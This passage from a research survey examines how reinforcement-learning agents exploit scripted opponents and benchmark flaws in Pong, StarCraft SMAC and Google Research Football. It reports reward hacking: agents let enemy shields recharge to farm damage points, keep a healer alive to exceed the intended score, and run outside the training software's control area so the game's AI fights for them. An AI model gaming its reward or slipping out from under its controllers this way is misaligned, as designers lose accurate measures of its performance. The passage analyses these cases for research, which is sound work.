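Even a near-perfect record against SimpleAgent is a poor guide to a policy's strength. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) trained agents against increasingly difficult scripts and then in a population of learning and scripted players. The resulting policy won 98.85% of its games against SimpleAgent and 96.23% against Skynet. Against six agents that plan ahead by search or communicate with their partners, it won between 1.75% and 30% of its games.

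## Pong: watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball

In football and Pommerman, learned policies profited from a script's mistakes. In the video game Pong, the script causes a different problem because it follows the ball so closely that its paddle shows where the ball is. Learned policies came to position their own paddle by watching the script's, and they won comfortably until researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

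### The game and its opponent

Pong is a video game imitation of table tennis. Two paddles move up and down at opposite sides of the screen, and a player scores a point when the other misses the ball. The first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the learner's points minus the opponent's, so scores range from −21, if the learner lost every point, to 21, if it won every point. Most studies use the version for the Atari 2600, an early games console, in which a script controls one of the paddles.

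In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain that the scripted opponent moves its paddle down if the ball is below the paddle and up if the ball is above it. The opponent does this even while the ball is moving away.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how closely the opponent's paddle follows the ball. They had a player that moves at random play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 100% when two quantities rise and fall in exact proportion, was 99.6%. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the heights, was 99.5%. A random player misses almost every ball, so the correlation may be weaker against a strong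 learner whose shots outpace the opponent's paddle.

Against this script, a policy that moves its paddle towards the opponent's height makes the same move on nearly every frame as one that moves towards the ball's height. It also earns nearly the same reward, so training does little to favour following the ball. Following the opponent's paddle may even be easier to learn, because the ball is small and flickers on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that their agents followed the paddle because of the flicker. Following the paddle is a shortcut, a cue or tactic that works in training only because of a regularity that need not hold elsewhere.

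### An early suspicion

Neuwirth and Riley suspected the problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), three years before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. They wanted a Pong program that could play against people in an interactive exhibit, so they built their own version of the game and wrote two scripts for the opponent. One tracks the ball all the time, as the Atari script does. The other tracks the ball only while it approaches the opponent and moves up or down at random while the ball travels towards the learner, so the learner can't use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball when it has to return it.

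A small network that trained against the constant tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. The same network never scored more than 15 points in a game when it trained against the partial tracker, even after 10,000 rounds, although an opponent that wanders between shots might seem easier to beat. Neuwirth and Riley then tested the network that had learned to beat the constant tracker against the partial tracker and human opponents, and it did no better than random moves. They suggested that it had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was.

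A larger ball might help if the original was too hard to see. Neuwirth and Riley increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, and the resulting agent outscored all their other agents and could compete with a person. It is unclear from their paper which of the two scripts this agent trained against, so the opponent may also have contributed to the improvement.

### A policy that people can read

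Neuwirth and Riley inferred the dependence on the opponent's paddle from a fall in performance, while Delfosse and colleagues found it by examining how a policy chose its moves. They had designed a type of agent called a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent), which makes each decision in stages that a person can inspect.

The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size. In these experiments a separate tool supplied the list by reading the game's memory. The second stage calculates relations between the objects, such as their speed or the vertical distance between them, using functions that people chose in advance. A small neural network then learns to pick actions from these numbers. After training, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that ends in an action. In a skiing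 game, for example, the tree steers right when the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag.

These restrictions did not lower the agent's score in Pong. It averaged 17.2 points, while an ordinary network that learned from screen images averaged 16.4. But in the example decision tree that Delfosse and colleagues published, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They discovered the correlation between the positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball only after they looked more closely at how the opponent moved.

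The agent was winning, so its score alone would not have raised this question. With the decision tree, the researchers could identify a specific cue and then remove it. But people supply the list of objects and relations, so the tree can only reveal a dependence on something in that list. The tree is also an imitation of the trained network and may not match it everywhere. And it gives no direct evidence about networks that learn from raw images. Delfosse and colleagues therefore tested both object-based and image-based agents in altered versions of the game.

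### Hiding the opponent

In the first altered version, NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The ball moves as before, so a policy that follows the ball could still return it. Both the SCoBots and the image-based networks fell to the level of random play. Networks trained with DQN, a different learning algorithm, did about as badly and could not return the ball.

Importance maps, the usual tool for inspecting image-based networks, had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision. Delfosse and colleagues' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play, since a good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim. But the opponent's paddle would also be highlighted if the network were using it to find the ball, because the maps show which parts of the image influence the decision,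 not why they do.

Earlier maps of a Pong agent had looked more suspicious. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. If u(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions for image I, and I′ is the same image with a blur around one point, the importance of that point is

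S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Greydanus and colleagues' agent beat the script in over 95% of games. As the ball approached, the agent's map highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of actions that worked because the ball and the opponent moved fully predictably. They took this as evidence that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

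That reading is plausible but uncertain. The network had a memory of earlier frames, so it could still have estimated the ball's position when a single frame was blurred. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version of the game that repeats the player's previous action at random a quarter of the time, which would disrupt any memorised sequence of moves. Their agents needed some live information about the ball, and the opponent's paddle provided it. Neither set of maps showed this dependence on the opponent's paddle.

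### An opponent that stands still

The second altered version, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible, but after returning the ball the opponent stays still until the learner hits it back. LazyEnemy is part of HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that Blüml and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari changes values in the console's memory while a game runs. For LazyEnemy, it checks the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball is heading for the learner, it freezes the opponent's paddle by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value.

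Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had trained only on the ordinary game, most of them for 200 million frames. They also asked people to play both versions. Their measure of change subtracts the score of random play, so that losing by a little less than a random player would doesn't count as skill:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the ordinary game, and M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the altered game. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The last column below shows the formula's results for the published scores.

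| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 (a variant of DQN) | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with the background masked out | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People with little practice | −15 | −12 | +55% |

Five of the six standard algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, dropped from 9 to 6, which is within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects and corrects its training data may explain this, but they did not test the idea. IMPALA also played ordinary Pong much worse than most of the others. It may have relied less on the shortcut and scored lower as a result, though six algorithms are too few to establish such a pattern.

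The PPO agents with a masked background are a more useful exception. They used the same learning algorithm as the PPO agent that collapsed, but their input showed only the game's objects. A second version of the mask gave almost the same result. This suggests that the form of the input affects which cue a policy learns to use. But the masked agents trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as long as the ordinary PPO agent, which may also have affected the result.

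### How much the altered games prove

When the opponent is hidden, even a network that had learned to follow the ball might fail, because neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar images. This network was trained on millions of images with two paddles and none with one. If that is why it failed, the collapse in NoEnemy would not be evidence of how it plays the normal game.

This objection applies much less to LazyEnemy. Its images contain the ball and both paddles, each in a place where it could appear in an ordinary match. The test still involves some novelty, because the ball can now approach the learner at a height far from the opponent's paddle, which was rare in training. But a policy that ignored the opponent's paddle would play as before, so a collapse shows that the paddle's position affects the learner's moves, although it doesn't show exactly how. The network may use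 the paddle's position to locate the ball, or it may use both positions and fail when the two are far apart.

The exceptions, IMPALA and the masked PPO agents, strengthen this answer. They had also trained only against the ordinary script and kept most of their scores, so the unfamiliar combinations don't make every network fail.

Most of these learners were missing balls in LazyEnemy that they would normally have returned. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a score of −15 means a defeat of about 21 to 6, and a player only concedes a point by missing the ball. If the learners had still returned the ball but could no longer score because the frozen opponent was standing somewhere else when they hit it, they would not have conceded so many points.

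A more direct test would shift only the opponent's paddle in ordinary frames, a few pixels at a time. These images would remain very close to those from training. If the learner's chosen move changed with the paddle, the paddle's position would clearly be the cause.

### Removing the opponent from the agent's inputs

Because a SCoBot works from a list of objects, Delfosse and colleagues could repair it by deleting the opponent from the list and retraining it. The new agent had no access to the opponent's position, so it had to use the ball. It averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, slightly more than the original agent's 17.2, and it could also play NoEnemy.

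This shows that a policy can win at Pong without seeing its opponent, so NoEnemy was still playable when the original networks failed at it. It does not explain why they failed. The repaired agent never received the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent did not change its inputs, and it was bound to pass that test. The evidence that the original networks used the position of the opponent's paddle comes from the decision tree and LazyEnemy.

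Delfosse and colleagues also gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, mainly because points are rare at the start of training. A random player takes about 2,230 steps on average to receive a reward for scoring, and the extra reward cut this to about 820. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward favors tracking the ball over tracking the opponent's paddle, which the ordinary score hardly does.

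Both repairs require knowing about the shortcut, or at least which objects matter. That is easy in Pong, but it would be much harder in a game where agents also have good reasons to use the opponent's position, because deleting it would remove both the shortcut and information they need to play sensibly.

### Shots that the script cannot return

A policy that ignores the opponent's paddle can still depend on the script. Delfosse and colleagues note that their repaired agent wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. A shot is steep only if the ball hits the outermost three pixels at either end of the agent's 16-pixel paddle. The agent learned these shots against a single script, and a different opponent might return them.

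Greydanus and colleagues had already described such a "kill shot". *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a DQN agent that perfected one after a few million training steps, always aiming at the upper or lower part of the court. The kill shot resembles the exploits in football and Pommerman because it makes the opponent lose the point, whereas the paddle shortcut only helps the learner return the ball.

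He and colleagues then tested the script-trained agent against other opponents. They trained new agents by self-play, with each agent playing either its immediate predecessor or a random choice from five recent copies of itself. These agents beat the script-trained one by an average of 15 to 20 points, although it had trained for 45 million steps and none of them for much more than half as long. He and colleagues also froze the script-trained agent and trained new opponents to beat it. Within about a million steps, these opponents were winning by close to 21 points, the largest possible margin.

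To see what the networks had learned about the ball, they also fitted a simple linear formula that used the activity in a network's last layer to predict where the ball would arrive on the agent's side. The formula explained 41% of the variation for the script-trained agent, with a typical error of about 17 pixels on a court 82 pixels high. For the self-play agents, it explained 55% to 57%, with a typical error of 14 to 15 pixels.

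The script-trained network thus carried less information about where the ball would land, as one would expect if it partly relied on the opponent's paddle. No rule ties a learned opponent's paddle to the ball, so self-play agents would need to follow the ball itself more closely. But He and colleagues did not test for the paddle shortcut, and their agent may have needed less information because its kill shots ended rallies early.

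### Simplified versions of other games

HackAtari contains more than 224 variations of more than 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues made most of them easier than the originals, because an agent that learned the original properly may still fail at a harder version. If an agent fails badly at a variation that people find no harder, it probably depended on something the game doesn't require.

Researchers tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every algorithm scored significantly worse overall on the altered games. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. IMPALA's average on the variations stayed above the level of professional human testers, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played in the study.

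The comparison with people used data from 128 of the 160 participants who completed the study. Each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. An example page from the study also describes the change to the player in advance, help that the agents did not get. The study covered 15 games, with only eight or nine players per game on average. In Pong, people's improvement from −15 to −12 is well within the margin of error. They also played poorly in absolute terms, and the PPO agent's −15 in LazyEnemy is not far below their −12. The study provides good evidence that people's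 play does not collapse when the opponent stands still, but little evidence that they play that version much better than the agents.

Most of the other variations don't involve an opponent's behaviour. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, colouring the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced DQN's score from 27 to 0, while people doubled theirs. A boxing game has a scripted opponent, but its variation only turns the learner's boxer red. With that change, PPO went from winning by 99 points to losing by 1.

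These failures show that the agents were fragile in many ways, but not that they had exploited a script. Some may only be reactions to unfamiliar colours. The overall drop across HackAtari is therefore a poor measure of how much learned policies depend on scripted opponents, and the LazyEnemy result is the relevant one.

### World models and readable code

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next, and then practise inside its predictions. The study froze the world models of five such agents and tested them separately from the policies. It found that strong players had weak models of the game, and the same gap appeared across a standard set of 26 Atari games. Some of the Pong results improved when the models were trained to reproduce the important parts of the image more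 accurately. The study concerns prediction rather than the paddle shortcut, but it likewise found that a high score in Pong does not prove that an agent has learned how the game works.

The other study, *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent whose knowledge is easier to read than a decision tree. The agent, built on a large language model, learns an unfamiliar game by writing down its rules in plain English. It turns the rules into program code, compares the code's predictions with what happens in the game, and revises both the rules and the code when the predictions are wrong. In Pong, a controller based on what the agent had learned won 21 to 0 in each of three games with different openings, without using the language model during play.

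A controller could score perfectly against the usual opponent by following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a different kind of game. If every wall seen so far stands in column 7, past observations fit the rules "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" equally well. In ordinary Pong, it is almost as hard to tell whether a controller follows the ball or the opponent's paddle. If the controller is written as code, a researcher can read the code to see whether it uses the opponent's position, then confirm the answer by playing the controller against an opponent that stands still.

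## StarCraft: an enemy army that follows one order

In a popular benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the enemy units follow a single order to march to a fixed spot and attack anything they meet. Papers usually call this enemy the game's built-in AI, which makes it sound more complex than it is. Teams controlled by learned policies have beaten it with tactics that the benchmark's designers wanted to test, and also by hiding until the march was over.

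### The battles

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced the benchmark, called SMAC. In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise an army. SMAC keeps only small battles, such as five Marines (soldiers with guns) against six. Each unit on the learned side is a separate agent that has a limited view of the battlefield and can see farther than it can shoot. The agents win by killing every enemy unit, and they lose if time runs out.

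SMAC is meant to test cooperation. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred cooperative tasks partly because competitive ones raise the awkward question of which opponents to evaluate against. A fixed script makes the enemy part of the environment, so a battle between two armies becomes a cooperative task for one team. The choice of opponent still affects the results, but it is the same for everyone who uses SMAC.

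### Removing the enemy's AI

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy as the hand-coded AI that comes with StarCraft II. According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), SMAC's designers claimed to use that AI's "very difficult" level. Michalski and colleagues had to reproduce the enemy because they were building a lighter copy of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II. They doubted that such simple behaviour came from a strong AI.

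Researchers switched the enemy AI between its difficulty levels on three SMAC maps, keeping the random seed fixed and having the learned side choose its actions at random. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the rewards matched to at least ten decimal places. Removing the AI player from the game altogether also changed nothing.

Michalski and colleagues conclude that the built-in AI never gives the enemy units orders. Their only order is an attack-move command in each map's file, which sends them to a point, usually the learned team's starting position. Units under this order attack whatever they meet on the way and stand guard when they arrive. They still pick targets by the game's automatic rules, so they offer real resistance, but the order does not make them retreat, regroup or search for agents they have missed.

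The test covered only three maps and a team that played at random, so the AI might still step in on another map or against a better team. Two other sources make the conclusion fairly secure. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the order as it appears in the map editor. *JaxMARL* (2023), which introduced a faster simulator for the same kind of battle, also describes SMAC's enemy as moving to a fixed location and attacking what it encounters.

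Some papers still use the older description. *MARPO* (2025), a paper on a new learning algorithm, describes SMAC's agents as fighting "built-in AI opponents". Even Deng and colleagues report a difficulty level of 7 for their experiments, although they know about the order in the map file.

A near-perfect win rate on SMAC is therefore no evidence that a team can beat StarCraft's AI at a very difficult level, because the team has only beaten units that march to a known place. Comparisons between algorithms are more reliable, because every algorithm faced the same enemy, probably even in studies that chose different difficulty levels. But as in football, one algorithm may rank above another because it exploits this enemy's predictable behavior better.

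### Kiting and blocking a corridor

Samvelyan and colleagues designed the maps so that a team needs specific tactics to win. One is kiting, which means getting enemies to chase you while staying far enough ahead to take little damage. On one map, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which must get close to strike. The Stalkers are faster, so they can shoot, retreat as the Zealots approach, then turn and shoot again.

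Another map puts six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, small creatures that win by surrounding their targets. The Zealots' best chance is to block a narrow corridor so that only a few Zerglings can reach them at once. In SMAClite's version, one learned team spread out in a line across the Zerglings' path, and the Zerglings crowded around its front.

Both tactics depend partly on how the enemy responds. Kiting works only on an enemy that keeps chasing, and a human player would eventually stop or try to cut off the Stalkers' escape. A human with 24 Zerglings might not enter the corridor at all. Staying out would be enough to win under SMAC's rules, because the learned team loses when time runs out. The scripted Zerglings go in because their order sends them there.

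Still, it would be odd to call these tactics exploits when the designers built the maps to require them. Kiting also uses real differences in speed and range, which would remain useful against a better opponent. But the designers presumably did not intend for a team to learn only the version that works on one script. Tests against a different enemy could show whether that has happened.

### Hiding until the march is over

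Deng and colleagues describe a clearer exploit on a map where three Stalkers and five Zealots face a slightly larger army of the same units. Part of the enemy army sometimes reaches its destination without being drawn into a fight, then gets stuck there. Learned teams exploited this by hiding at first and later attacking the stranded units one at a time. The researchers write that many learned models won this way, but they don't say how many.

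This follows from the attack-move order, which gives the units no instruction to look for the agents or help each other once they arrive. Like the offside trap in Google Research Football, the tactic can be sensible in general, but it works here because the script repeats a basic mistake.

The enemy's automatic targeting can also be exploited. On a map where two Marines fight one Zealot, the Zealot turns towards whichever Marine is attacking it. The Marines learned to take turns shooting, which kept the Zealot changing direction. After two million training steps, all five algorithms that Deng and colleagues tested won at least 98% of these battles.

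The researchers then wrote a Zealot that stays on one target. One Marine now has to run while the other shoots, and none of the five algorithms won any test battles, even after ten million steps of training against the new enemy. The alternating trick depended on the old targeting rule. But since no policy beat the new Zealot, the experiment doesn't show whether the algorithms failed to learn a skill or the battle is close to unwinnable.

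### Agents that see only the clock

Another weakness of SMAC is that little changes between battles. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams of agents that received only an identity number and the current time step, and compared them with agents that had the usual view of the battle. The restricted agents could not see teammates or enemies, so they could learn only a timetable of actions.

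The experiments used MAPPO and QMIX, two standard algorithms for training teams. With MAPPO, the agents that saw only the clock did as well as the others on four maps, including one with 24 units on each side. On several harder maps, the clock-only agents did clearly worse but still won many battles. At least one algorithm learned a good timetable on all but four maps.

A timetable works only if the battle unfolds in nearly the same way each time. In SMAC, the same units always start in the same places, and the enemy always follows the same order. A large enough change to either would make the timetable fail. A blind team's success therefore shows that the battle as a whole is predictable, but it does not directly measure how exploitable the script is.

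Ellis and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, SMACv2, which randomizes the unit types and starting positions in each battle. Teams that see only the clock fail at it. The enemy also needed a new script, since marching to one fixed point makes little sense when the agents can start anywhere. According to *JaxMARL*, the enemy now pursues the nearest agent and can switch back and forth between targets as different agents come closest. A team that watches the battle could still learn to exploit this targeting rule.

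On the map where teams hide from the enemy, successful teams needed to see what was happening, because it is one of the four maps that no timetable could solve. They still relied on the script's mistake, and being able to see presumably helped them notice when the enemy's units had become stuck.

### Changing how the enemy fights

SMAC-Hard keeps SMAC's maps and replaces the marching order with scripts that researchers can edit. Deng and colleagues produced these scripts with the help of large language models, which planned tactics for both sides, wrote them as code and revised them after simulated battles. At the start of each battle, the program can pick one of several scripts at random.

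A preliminary experiment pitted ten Marines against eleven. One version of the enemy always attacked the nearest agent, another always attacked the weakest, and a third chose between these two rules at random. QMIX and MAPPO reached perfect or near-perfect win rates against either fixed rule within two million steps. Against the random version, they won only 36.88% and 39.38% of battles.

If the enemy's rule is to attack the nearest agent, a wounded Marine should fall back, but if the rule is to attack the weakest, the wounded Marine should move forward as bait while the others shoot. A team that doesn't know which rule it faces has to find out during the battle, and it can lose a Marine if it makes a mistake. But slow learning may be part of the difficulty. In the full benchmark, where the scripts on this map also vary, the same two algorithms had similar win rates after two million steps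 but reached 68% and 57% after ten million.

Deng and colleagues also trained teams for ten million steps in ordinary SMAC and then tested them against the mixed scripts without further training. QMIX had the following results on some of the maps.

| Battle | Ordinary enemy, after 2 million steps | Mixed scripts, after training on the ordinary enemy | Mixed scripts, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
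| 3 Marines against 3 | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 95% | 0% | 68% |
| 2 Marines against 1 Zealot | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 99% | 34% | 99% |
| 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots | 99% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 78% | 53% | 34% |

All four algorithms in this test scored exactly zero on 12 of the 23 maps. The new scripts could sometimes be beaten, though. The first row of the table shows that QMIX won nearly every battle between three Marines a side after training against them, while the policy trained on ordinary SMAC almost never won the same battle.

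Something besides the enemy's tactics may have contributed to such a complete failure. Deng and colleagues rebuilt part of the software that connects the agents to StarCraft II so that scripts could command the second army. A small difference there could make a trained network fail whatever the enemy did. The simplest check would be to run the old policies in the new software against the original marching order, but the researchers don't report doing this. The zeros are therefore strong evidence that the policies were fragile, but weaker evidence that the enemy's script was the only cause.

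The maps with Stalkers and Zealots are an exception. Deng and colleagues suggest that a team can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively but needs strict kiting against four or five, and so learns a skill that also works on new scripts. They write that win rates against the mixed scripts rise with the difficulty of the map. This is true of only two of the four algorithms, MAPPO and one other. QMIX did best against four Zealots, and HAPPO's win rate fell from 37% against three Zealots to zero against four or five.

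Even so, three of the four algorithms won between 45% and 86% of their battles on the two harder maps, much more than on most other maps. This supports the view that kiting is a real skill. Against five Zealots, QMIX did even better after training on the ordinary enemy than after training on the mixed scripts, possibly because a predictable opponent made kiting easier to learn.

There is no such evidence for blocking the corridor. All four algorithms scored zero on that map against the mixed scripts, perhaps because the new Zerglings did not march into the trap. But the map is hard to learn even against the ordinary enemy, and QMIX had not won any battles there after two million steps. The policies in the test may never have learned to block the corridor.

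Later researchers have adopted SMAC-Hard, and Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, extended it with opponents produced by learning algorithms.

### Varying the enemy along several axes

A more systematic test comes from Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used SMAX, the simulator from JaxMARL, whose enemy scripts are easy to change. Their scripts vary along five axes:

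- whether the enemy shoots at all
- whether it attacks the closest agent, the weakest or a random one
- whether it is persistent
- whether it heads for the centre of the map, for the agents or in random directions
- whether its other targeting rule favours the closest agent, the weakest or a random one

The possible combinations give 63 scripts. Each can start at one of three distances from the learned team, which makes 189 enemies. The researchers trained teams against 3, 10 or 30 of these, then tested them on those enemies and on held-out ones. The table gives average win rates over five maps, with eight training runs on each.

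| Enemies in training | Held-out enemies | MAPPO, enemies from training | MAPPO, held-out enemies | QMIX, enemies from training | QMIX, held-out enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75.7% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 53.7% | 19.7% | 58.3% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 10 | 53.5% | 17.2% | 52.2% | 23.4% |
| Average of the three | | 61.0% | 34.5% | 58.1% | 33.9% |

On average, both algorithms' win rates fell by more than 40% against enemies they had not trained on, even though these enemies were not very different from the ones in training. All of them came from the same 189 combinations, and a new enemy could differ from a training enemy along only one axis.

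The table doesn't establish that training against more enemies makes a team worse at handling new ones, because each row uses a different set of held-out enemies and the sets differ in difficulty. The 30 training enemies include five that never shoot and eleven that move in random directions, while the ten held-out enemies all shoot and only one moves at random. Enemies that don't shoot or that move at random are presumably easier to beat, so some of the drop from training to held-out enemies would appear even if the team had not overfitted.

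The first row is a cleaner comparison because all six enemies shoot and start at the same distance, and both sets contain the same mix of movement rules. MAPPO lost about nine percentage points there and QMIX about two. These results suggest that teams do overfit to scripts in this benchmark, but less than the averages imply. To measure the overfitting properly, one could train a second group of teams on the held-out enemies and use their win rates as the standard.

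Kim and colleagues also gave MAPPO a module that infers from recent events what kind of enemy it faces. This raised its average against held-out enemies only from 34.5% to 40.1%. Their own training method, which rewards agents for actions likely to influence the enemy's later moves, reached 59.5%.

Kim and colleagues contrast their benchmark, which varies the enemy's behaviour on a familiar map, with SMACv2, which varies the armies and their positions. However, their two larger tests also change the starting distance, so some of the drop in those tests may come from the map.

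### Letting enemy shields recover

One well-known exploit in SMAC came from the reward rather than the enemy's orders. Some StarCraft units have shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses any health and grow back after a pause in the fighting. SMAC's designers rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields. In *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Samvelyan recalls that the policies stopped finishing off shielded enemies and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

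The form of the reward explains why this paid. Michalski and colleagues give the total for a battle as

R = 20 × (D + 10K + 200W) / (H + 10N + 200)

Here D is the damage the agents deal, K is the number of enemies they kill, and W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. H is the enemy's total health and shields at the start, and N is the number of enemy units. The scaling gives exactly 20 to a team that wins without any enemy recovering.

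If five enemies each have 100 points of health and 50 of shields, H is 750 and the denominator is 1,000. Each time a full shield grows back and the agents shoot it down again, D rises by 50 and the team gains another point. Doing this four times earns as much as the bonus for winning, which the team can still collect if it wins before time runs out.

Dharna and colleagues say the designers patched the exploit, but give no figures for how often it occurred. A similar case in SMAClite is better documented. On one map, the enemy army includes a Medivac, an aircraft that heals other units. A team trained with MAPPO learned to leave the Medivac until last and to stop shooting at wounded enemy soldiers so that it could heal them. The team averaged 24.63 points, above the intended maximum of 20.

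The best algorithms in the original SMAC barely reached 17.5 on the same map. Michalski and colleagues think this is because SMAC's code compares the enemy's health before and after each step, so enemy healing takes points away from the agents. SMAClite counts only the damage. The two simulators differ in other ways, but this explanation fits how the agents behaved.

The enemy's script may have made the shield exploit easier. JaxMARL left shields out of SMAX because they recharge only after ten seconds away from combat, which rarely happens in a short battle. A more aggressive enemy might never have allowed such a pause. But a better script would not remove the incentive, because the formula would still reward agents twice for damaging the same shield. SMAC's optional reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat removes it, although early agents that trained without the damage reward found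 a different exploit and ran off the battlefield.

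## Exploits of the software around the match

The StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield won more often because the game's own AI then took over their units and fought for them. They exploited a weakness in the software that ran the match, whereas an offside trap exploits how the opposing script plays. Other learning systems have won by crashing the opposing program or tampering with a chess game's files.

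### StarCraft: letting the game's AI fight

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster, one of the designers of the SMAC benchmark, recalls that agents in the first experiments were rewarded only for the result, not for damage or kills. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the teams were learning to fight. When they looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of what Foerster calls the "field of control", the area in which the training software gave the orders. Outside it, the game's AI, which Foerster describes as "pretty competent", took over.

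The rise in the reward curve reflected real wins, because if the reward depends only on the result, its average can rise only when the team wins more often. In the shield exploit, agents earned reward for something other than winning. Here the reward measured the right thing, but the curve does not show which program did the fighting.

Running away is also much easier to learn than fighting. A team that acts at random rarely beats an army, so early in training it has few wins to learn from. To win by fighting, several separate agents have to learn to attack the same enemies and protect each other, whereas they can leave the area if each just keeps walking in one direction. Some teams probably wandered over the edge by chance and won, and training then made them more likely to do it again.

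The designers changed the boundary so that the game's AI no longer stepped in. They could have penalised the agents for leaving instead, but the penalty would have had to be large enough. Suppose a win scores +1 and a defeat −1, and a team wins 10% of its battles if it fights and 60% if it runs away. Its average score is −0.8 for fighting and +0.2 for running away, so running away still scores higher unless the penalty is at least 1 per battle. Dharna and colleagues class the case as a flaw in the environment because the designers repaired the environment. They add that a penalty would have made it a flaw in the reward, although the agents' behaviour would have been the same.

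Samvelyan and colleagues describe two other limits on built-in help in the published benchmark. In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit under attack fires back without an order. The designers gave the learned side modified units that don't do this, while the enemy's units still do. They also let agents target only enemies within shooting range. Otherwise an agent could pick a distant enemy and the game would move the unit there automatically. The stated aim of the first change is to make agents find their own tactics, but it also makes a unit without orders much less useful in a fight.

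It is unclear what took control of the runaway units. Michalski and colleagues found that the game's AI player gives no orders to the enemy army in SMAC, so it would be a little surprising if it had commanded the learned policy's army. Foerster may be referring to the automatic reactions that the designers later switched off. The account is a recollection published seven years after the benchmark, and it includes no win rates. It is still good evidence that the handover happened, because Foerster was there and the designers had to fix it.

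### Football: giving players back to the script

Google Research Football had a similar problem in its single-player mode, where a script moves the learner's teammates. Kurach and colleagues at first included an action that changed which player the learner controlled while defending, as people often do in football video games. The learned policies tended to use this action to return players to the script's control, so the designers removed it.

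The script for these teammates is simple but sensible. For example, they run towards the ball when their team doesn't have it. Early in training, almost any player defends better under this script than under the policy, so switching away from a defender near the ball would improve the defence at once, without the policy learning anything about defending. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Kurach and colleagues report the behaviour in one sentence, without figures. Removing the option to switch also had a small drawback, since the learner can no longer choose which defender to control.

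Researchers still have to block a more direct version of the same route. The simulator has a "Built-in AI" action that hands control of a player to the script. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, first released in 2025, gives each player 18 actions and excludes this one. The study compares its learned teams with the script, and the comparison would mean little if a team could play as the script does by choosing the built-in action at every step.

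Such a team would also do no better than about even against the script, whereas the learned teams in Song and colleagues' experiments won most of their matches. Handing over control is therefore a poor choice in the long run, but early on it works better than anything else the policy tries. A policy that settles on it gets little practice at anything better. Removing the action forces the policy to play through the early period when it performs badly.

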